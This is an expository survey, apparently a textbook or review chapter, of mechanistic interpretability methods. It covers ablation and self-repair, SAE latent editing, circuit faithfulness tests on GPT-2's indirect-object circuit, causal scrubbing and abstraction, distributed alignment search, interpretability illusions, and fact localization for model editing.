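OR-type redundancy occurs in real language models. When researchers ablated name movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads, called backup name movers, partly compensated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. At middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the top answer's logit. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer promoting the answer more strongly, and part from MLP layers suppressing it less than usual.

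*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

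Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Because of this variation, a simple correction, such as multiplying every measured effect by a constant, would not work.

Possibly 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm rather than from other heads or neurons. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the transformer computes its logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5,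 although no other component has changed its output.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the remaining compensation isn't a response to damage either, because some later components always oppose an earlier component's signal and have less to oppose when that component is ablated. Suppose one component adds 0.5 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.3, in proportion to that signal. Ablating the first component removes both effects, and the lost subtraction looks exactly like self-repair of 0.3.

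If a dormant backup took over, the small drop of 0.2 understates what the component was doing, but if another part of the network was already cancelling some of the component's signal, 0.2 is its correct net effect in the intact network.

Varying the dose can distinguish a backup from a counterweight. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise, while a counterweight should change linearly with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

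This is good evidence for counterweights on that task. But the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same pattern, so other mechanisms may also be involved.

Testing heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 Small, including eight known backups. Ranking by the damage from ablating each head alone identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.60, not far above chance. Ranking by how much each head's importance grew after the three main name movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that the backup response grew as the researchers removed ten heads one after another, while the heads that had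 been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

### Editing a sparse autoencoder's latents

Researchers can ablate or patch several SAE latents at once and still leave the reconstruction error in place. If z′ contains the edited latents and D is the matrix of latent directions, the edited activation is

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

An SAE that explains 65% of the variance, like the least accurate of those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, leaves a reconstruction error about √0.35 ≈ 0.59 times as large as the activation's typical distance from its mean. Deleting that error can easily have a larger effect than changing one latent.

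Suppose the baseball latent is active on the Babe Ruth prompt. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction, with every latent unchanged, lowers the logit difference by 0.5. Also setting the latent to zero increases the total drop to 0.6. A researcher who looked only at the total would attribute the whole drop to the latent, when zeroing it added only about 0.1.

Keeping the error avoids this mistake, but the error may contain part of the concept, as it did for harmful intent in Smith and colleagues' study. The network may therefore still be using the concept even if ablating a latent has no effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that keeping the error does not guarantee a natural activation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that an unnatural activation can produce the expected answer by a route the network does not normally use.

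An edit should also change only what it is meant to change, and the RAVEL benchmark tests this. To change a model's answer about Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer about the city's language, someone might take the latents thought to represent a city's country and replace their values on a prompt about Paris with their values on a prompt about Tokyo.

An edit that makes the intended change 60% of the time and leaves the other attributes unchanged 90% of the time scores (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75. Replacing a city's whole activation with Tokyo's can score about 0.5, the same as making no edit, because it changes the other attributes along with the country. The two rates are therefore more informative than their average.

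The second rate assumes that the attributes are independent inside the network. If a model computes the language from the country, an accurate edit to the country should change the language too, and RAVEL would count that change as an error.

### How much would any change of the same size do?

Even a precise edit may do damage only because the network is fragile at that point, in which case any change of the same size would do as much damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests this on a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba, another way of passing information between parts of an image. Mean ablation adds a vector to a block's output, equal to the mean output minus the current output. The null baseline adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the change is just as large and enters at the same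 place, but it no longer cancels what the block computed.

In the smallest model, ablating the block that seemed most important reduced accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes reduced it by 1.29 points on average. Across all 12 blocks, the accuracy losses from real and shuffled changes differed by an average of only 0.02 points. Ranking blocks by the loss from ablation would mostly have shown where the network was fragile.

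Comparing ablation with the null can detect a difference when there is one. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real ablation caused a drop up to 4.2 points larger than the shuffled change did in some layers. But in the earliest layer, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real one only 1.4. Shuffling can put large values in entries that are normally small, which makes it unusually harmful. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried a null that flips the signs of randomly chosen entries without changing their sizes, and it gave the same overall result for MambaVision.

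That result is easy to misread because ablating one MambaVision block does little damage to begin with, 0.34 points on average in the smallest model against 2.1 in DeiT-Small. The share of the damage specific to a block's content was similar to that in Swin-T, which, like DeiT-Small, is an attention-only classifier. Ablating all six attention blocks together caused a drop of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects, while shuffling the changes in a way that kept them aligned across blocks caused a drop of 7.8. The content of these blocks therefore matters, but ablating them one at a time understates its effect, as it does with the two redundant parts of an OR gate.

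Resample ablation does not control for the size of the change. If a component's outputs on two inputs vary independently around the same mean with variance σ², the average squared difference between them is 2σ², while the average squared distance from the mean is σ². Resampling therefore changes the output by about √2 times as much as mean ablation does, and this larger change alone may cause some of the extra damage.

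For SAEs, the corresponding baseline is the effect of editing other latents chosen at random. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* used this baseline on a small network that forecasts how much option traders expect a stock fund's price to move. Five groups of latents, each matching a known financial quantity, appeared consistently when the researchers retrained the SAE. Patching the group that represented how far an option's strike price is from the market price had 4.49 times the effect of patching random latents. The other four groups had no more effect than random latents, even though linear probes on the SAE's latents could predict several of the same quantities.

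One of those four represented an earlier measurement of skew, the difference in expected movement between options with high and low strike prices. Patching it alone had no more effect than patching a random latent. Patching it together with the strike-price latent produced a larger interaction than most random pairs did (p = 0.03), so the network may use skew only together with the strike price.

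## Testing a proposed circuit or algorithm

Patching one component supports a claim about that component, but many explanations attribute a whole task to a set of components, called a circuit. Researchers then need to test whether the circuit can do the task without the rest of the network, whether it leaves anything out, and whether its parts play their proposed roles.

### The indirect-object circuit

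The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. The model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit by working backwards from the output and patching the connections between attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

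A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues assign these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, mainly to three groups:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John".
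- Name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads also detect the repeated name, but in a different way. The circuit also includes the backup name movers and negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the loss when they are wrong.

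The explanation covers only attention heads. The tests of the circuit left the MLPs intact, but GPT-2 Small cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are ablated. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences from the same template that contain three different names. These averages preserve the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not which name occurs twice.

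Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. Removing a set of heads K from the circuit leaves C \ K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model should stay similar when they lose the same heads, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K within C.
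- Minimality: every head v should matter, so there should be some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The sets K handle redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the explanation. Removing C₁ from both the proposed circuit and the full model reveals the omission, because the circuit is then empty while the model still works. Redundancy creates the opposite problem for minimality. If the proposed circuit includes both C₁ and C₂, removing one head from C₁ has no effect until C₂ is removed too.

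The IOI circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Its completeness is less convincing. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The first two methods found only small gaps, but the third found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit fails the strict completeness criterion. For minimality, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This is a weak test because the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head.

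"Interpretability in the Wild" also compared the circuit with a simpler one that has no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random sets or whole groups of components showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, although the targeted search found similarly large gaps for both.

An explanation should also predict what the model does on new kinds of input. If GPT-2 Small discards whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the introduction of Mary and John and the clause in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede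 that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which heads matter, but not what information they carry. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test both at once.

Suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. On the sentence about Mary and John, it should then be safe to replace their output with their output on "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", because the second name is the repeated one in both. Heads that the explanation calls irrelevant could take their output from any sentence. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements together:

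1. Write the explanation as a graph that states which parts of the network matter, what each one computes and which earlier parts it depends on.
2. Choose an input and start from the network's output.
3. For each part that matters, choose a random input on which it should have the same value. For parts that should not matter, choose any input.
4. Do the same for the parts that feed into those, and so on back to the input.
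5. Compute the output from all these substitutes and measure how much of the network's performance survives.

If the explanation is right, performance should not change. In this example it should fall, because Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads also carry information about the name itself, although its position matters more.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The explanation was that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks the nesting. The explanation scored 88% with added details about how the first two heads do this, 84% with details about the third instead, and 72% with both.

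On this scale, 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. Because the normal loss was only 0.0003, a score of 72% means the scrubbed network had about 28% of the loss it would have with shuffled labels, which is a lot for a network that rarely makes mistakes.

The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in the text, they predict "ley" after the next "Durs". The simplest account of these heads recovered 35% of performance in a two-layer model. Letting information flow along several more paths raised this to 86%.

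A few months after publication, one member of the team wrote that they didn't really know what these numbers meant, or whether such explanations were mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later said the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the group to stop working on it. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

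A high score can also be misleading. If two features always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component represents. An explanation may also score higher if it omits heads that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers, because scrubbing removes their opposition by replacing their output with output from random inputs.

Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of compute, because it treats every path through the network separately and the number of paths grows exponentially. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) made the computation manageable by testing only whether each connection matters, not what information it carries. Its algorithm, ACDC, ablates one connection at a time and leaves it out of the circuit if the output hardly changes.

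### Causal abstraction

The replacements in causal scrubbing should leave the output unchanged. In causal abstraction, researchers make replacements that should change the output in a way they can predict. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. The test makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network:

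1. Take a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which S = 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Take a source input, (4, 5, 6), for which S = 9.
3. In the algorithm, replace S = 3 with S = 9. The answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activation at L with its value from the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

This swap is an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

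One successful swap is not enough, because other hypotheses may predict the same answer. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so transferring any two of them gives 12. A source of (2, 5, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L contributes to the answer | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
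| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

Even if every possible swap succeeded, L could hold either the sum of x and y or the two numbers separately, with a later layer adding them, because each swap would have the same result in both cases. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore uses separate hypotheses for a GPT-2 Small model trained on this task: a layer may hold all three numbers separately, both the sum of two of them and the third, or the total.

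Causal scrubbing would test the same example differently. It could replace L's activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 7), since x + y = 3 in both cases. The answer should stay at 6, but it would also stay at 6 if no later layer used L. Scrubbing would reveal the mistake only by randomising the rest of the network as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest test of this kind and causal scrubbing as the most permissive.

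Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained on logical inference with words such as "every" and "no". A BERT model was 88% accurate, and its internal structure partly matched an algorithm based on logic. A simpler network was 46% accurate and showed no such match. So the method does not find the proposed structure in every network, though a network that cannot do the task is easy to rule out.

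### Finding the direction that stores a variable

A network can be right on every input and still fail the swap test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network with two neurons that computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ represents p and h₂ represents q. Let the base input be p = 0, q = 1 and the source input be p = 1, q = 1. Replacing p in the algorithm with its source value changes the answer to "true". Replacing h₁ in the network with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Across all 32 possible swaps (16 pairs of inputs and two variables), the network's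 output matches the algorithm's on 30.

The network does keep p and q apart, but along directions that are rotated by 20 degrees from its neurons. Swapping along those directions gives an accuracy of 100%. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. If R is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular vectors of length one, the edited activation is

x′ = x_base + RᵀR(x_source − x_base)

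This replaces the part of the activation that lies along the k directions and leaves the rest unchanged. DAS adjusts R by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, so that the output after each swap matches the algorithm's answer as often as possible. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many directions to use for each variable. Researchers still use DAS on larger models, for instance in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

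Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks, but the results meant different things. In the first task, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The network had computed whether each pair matched, and this information could not be split into representations of the individual objects. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that was identical except for one word, with "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other, for example. The apparent representation of the relation "dog entails mammal" was actually separate representations of the two words. Accuracy alone did not reveal this difference, which is the ambiguity between x + y and separate copies of x and y.

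Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises the same score that researchers then report, so they need to test the directions it finds on new pairs of inputs. Even a direction that scores well on new pairs may do so for reasons unrelated to the network's normal computation.

### How ablation choices change the score

Circuit scores depend on details that researchers often treat as routine. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the IOI circuit, changing one part of the method at a time.

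Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, which changes what every later component receives from them. Ablating a connection is more precise because it directly changes the input to only one component. It also fits the hypothesis better, since the circuit specifies which heads pass information to which. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions named in the circuit, the score rose from around 87% to well over 100%. The circuit alone favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did, so parts of the model outside the circuit must have been reducing that advantage.

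The score also fell when the replacement values came from single sentences instead of averages, and when the researchers ablated all token positions instead of only those outside the circuit. It was lower for sentences that repeat the second name (Mary and John, then John) than for those that repeat the first (John and Mary, then John).

A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.1/2.25 ≈ 93%. Averaging the two percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average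 but not on many single examples.

Some of these choices change what the test measures. To pass a test that uses zero ablation, a circuit must include the heads that signal that a name should come next, while mean ablation tests only how the model picks the right name. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be best only for a particular ablation method and metric.

### Statistical tests against random circuits

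A faithfulness score of 87% also needs a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a program that builds transformers with known circuits. The others were the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, one that completes Python documentation, and one that picks a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". They began with three strict tests:

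- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
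|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit and the model. A circuit 1% worse than the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half of the inputs and far below it on the rest would pass. A circuit also passes the first two tests when the data show no clear difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real differences.

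The IOI circuit's failure on minimality does not contradict Wang and colleagues' result. Wang and colleagues could remove other heads first, so that a backup head would affect the output, whereas Shi and colleagues removed connections from the intact circuit. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the later-year circuit's, without making the circuit less faithful.

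The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Even a random circuit that large can easily miss something essential. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it includes them all only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. The result is good evidence that the published circuits contain important connections, but not that they are complete.

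Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. Removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the removed values were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they were set to zero (zero ablation). Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Confidence bounds that survive monitoring

Researchers often watch a score as an experiment runs and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not account for this, because each look is another chance for the score to look good by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that hold simultaneously at every point in the experiment, with 95% probability.

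The tighter version works like a series of bets. For each possible true average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m. After n tests with scores Y₁ to Y_n, all between 0 and 1, the gambler has

K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

where each bet λ_t depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore reject any m against which the gambler reaches 20.

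Asiaee applied this to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads, measuring how much of the correct behaviour returned when the heads' clean activations were patched into a corrupted run. For the 13-head circuit, it took 102 tests to establish an average recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 under a simpler bound. But a circuit with only the three name movers met the same threshold in 110 tests. Patching late heads also restores what earlier heads computed for them, so a high recovery score is weak evidence that the circuit is complete. The score is also capped at 1, so it can't show the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

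The bounds apply only to the chosen metric and interventions. In a digit classifier that Asiaee reduced from 512 hidden units to 256, agreement with the original fell from 0.99 to 0.69 when each unit's chance of being swapped rose from 10% to 50%. Picking the best of many circuits requires a further correction. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) recommends comparing selected heads with matched controls on data not used in the selection.

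### Transformers with known circuits

None of these tests can compare the circuit proposed for a real model with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct one. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance.

Even when a model's algorithm is known, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. One Tracr model computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions. These are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves them unchanged and the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* included the connection in the correct circuit but tested three search methods that relied on resampling, and all three lost points. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct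 circuit to match the ablation and made all three methods score connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Compiled weights differ from those of trained networks, so a method that works on compiled networks may not work on trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers to contain chosen circuits, including one for the IOI task. They built on interchange intervention training, which penalises a network whenever its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows why ordinary training is not enough. It describes a network that is right on all four of its inputs but agrees with the intended algorithm on only 26 of 32 swaps. Gupta and colleagues also trained the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. This makes the correct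 circuit clear, but real networks may not separate so cleanly into parts that matter for a task and parts that don't.

A published circuit is a poor standard for grading AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that reports the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the main groups of heads in the IOI circuit and listed individual heads, citing the literature but wrongly crediting Anthropic.

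### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these tests into a common benchmark. It covers four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, and five models, including one from InterpBench.

The first part compares methods for finding circuits, with random circuits as a baseline. It scores circuits across a range of sizes, and it separates performing the task well from behaving like the full model, because a single faithfulness score can mix these up. A circuit with 120% of the model's logit difference performs the task well but is 20 percentage points away from matching the full model. The best methods either used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection or learned which connections to keep.

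The second part tests whether methods can locate a variable from an algorithm, and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy. DAS did best, which is unsurprising because it trains its directions on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores. SAE latents did no better than neurons (the individual entries of the activation).

That comparison is more damaging to SAEs, because those entries have no special meaning in the residual stream. The result also differs from the one in SAEBench, where single latents detected concepts clearly better than single entries did. This may be partly because MIB lets a method select many entries at once, and a large enough set can capture a variable that no single entry represents.

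## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Editing a network along a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) can change the network's answer exactly as predicted, but through a pathway that the unedited network never uses.

### Two useless directions that work together

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first tracks a concept, with 1 for baseball and −1 for football, but no later layer uses it. The second sets the output but is 0 on every input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

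The original run gives (−1, 0) and the source run gives (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces the original's projection onto v, which is −1/√2, with the source's, which is 1/√2:

(−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

| Patch from the source run | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0, unchanged |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0, unchanged |
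| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0, unchanged |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch works because the two runs differ in the first number, and moving along the diagonal turns that difference into a change in the second number, which was never 1 in either run. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores the concept along the diagonal.

The problem can't be detected from the size of the edit, because the edit's length (√2) is less than the distance between the two natural activations (2). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction is never longer than the difference between the two activations, so it can activate a dormant pathway without any unusually large values.

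### The illusion in GPT-2

MLP layers are a likely place for an intervention to succeed for the wrong reason. Each one in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix converts their values into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The hidden activation can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used the IOI task, in which the output of the S-inhibition heads signals which of two name positions the name movers should avoid. They searched with DAS for a direction that carries this position, first in the hidden units of an MLP layer between the two groups of heads, then in the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task from the MLP layer. The scores below give the share of the logit difference that each patch removed on sentences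 with new names and templates. At 100%, the right name no longer has a higher logit than the wrong one, and above 100% the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

| Patch | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. This resembles the two-number example. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part (here, the part that does not affect where the name movers attend) made little difference.

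Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. Finding such a direction is therefore no evidence that the layer had learned to represent name position.

They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. The MLP's input contains the feature, so its hidden activations vary with the feature, including along directions that the output matrix ignores. Some other hidden direction will write the feature to the residual stream if anything activates it. To find a direction of the kind described, DAS only has to combine an ignored direction that varies with the feature and the direction that writes it.

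### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such cases will be common in MLP layers. But they regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information, and they object to both the test and the evidence.

Wu and colleagues object to the test using a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value clearly carries the signal. Yet when they removed the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, the remaining part kept only 20% of the effect. The test would reject a direction that both sides consider genuine.

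The 20% depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale such directions to length one, and with that step the patch along (0, 2, 1)/√5 keeps the full effect. The same patch for this network's illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also keeps the full effect, because the output weights respond to only one direction and both reduce to it. The test still fails here, but by accepting both directions. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test can be more informative there.

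Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, compared with around 85% in some of their own work on another model. They add that the logit difference can fall sharply while the probabilities barely change. For example, it halves if the probability of the right answer drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. In GPT-2, though, the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of about 6 to 1. This is a considerable effect for one direction in one layer, even if it rarely changes the answer.

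Their criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions for facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the other fact's answer and have no more general effect.

The two sides mostly agree on the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own search, interventions on the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, and interventions on the MLP flipped 4%. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

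They still disagree about what the MLP direction means. In the two-number example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1, so one could say the network represents the concept twice, with effects that cancel. Both this description and the one with a disconnected and a dormant direction are consistent with the algebra. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is less likely in GPT-2, because it would have to occur in a great many MLP layers and because random weights produce it too.

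On either description, the MLP as a whole does not help the unedited model pick the right name, so the choice between them matters less than it seems for a claim about mechanism. Wu and colleagues are right that the direction is a real property of the network, but it would be a mistake to cite it as part of how GPT-2 does the task.

A direction that outperforms the whole activation isn't necessarily suspect. The residual-stream direction did so, by 140.7% to 123.6%, and it passed the other tests. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes this, and stresses that Makelov and colleagues define the illusion by its mechanism, not by the size of its effect.

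### Finding a fact and editing it

If an edit can work through a dormant route, its success does not show that the edited layer originally held the information. This matters for attempts to correct facts in language models, where researchers first located a fact and then edited the weights there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit it. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of the prompt, restores the clean outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used ROME, which edits one MLP layer's output matrix, to make the model give a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

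"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether causal tracing, which estimates the layers where a model stores a fact, predicts where edits to that fact will succeed. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. If location mattered, edits at a layer should have worked best for the facts that tracing found there. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

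These figures alone could mislead, because ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to force the right answer from a noised prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

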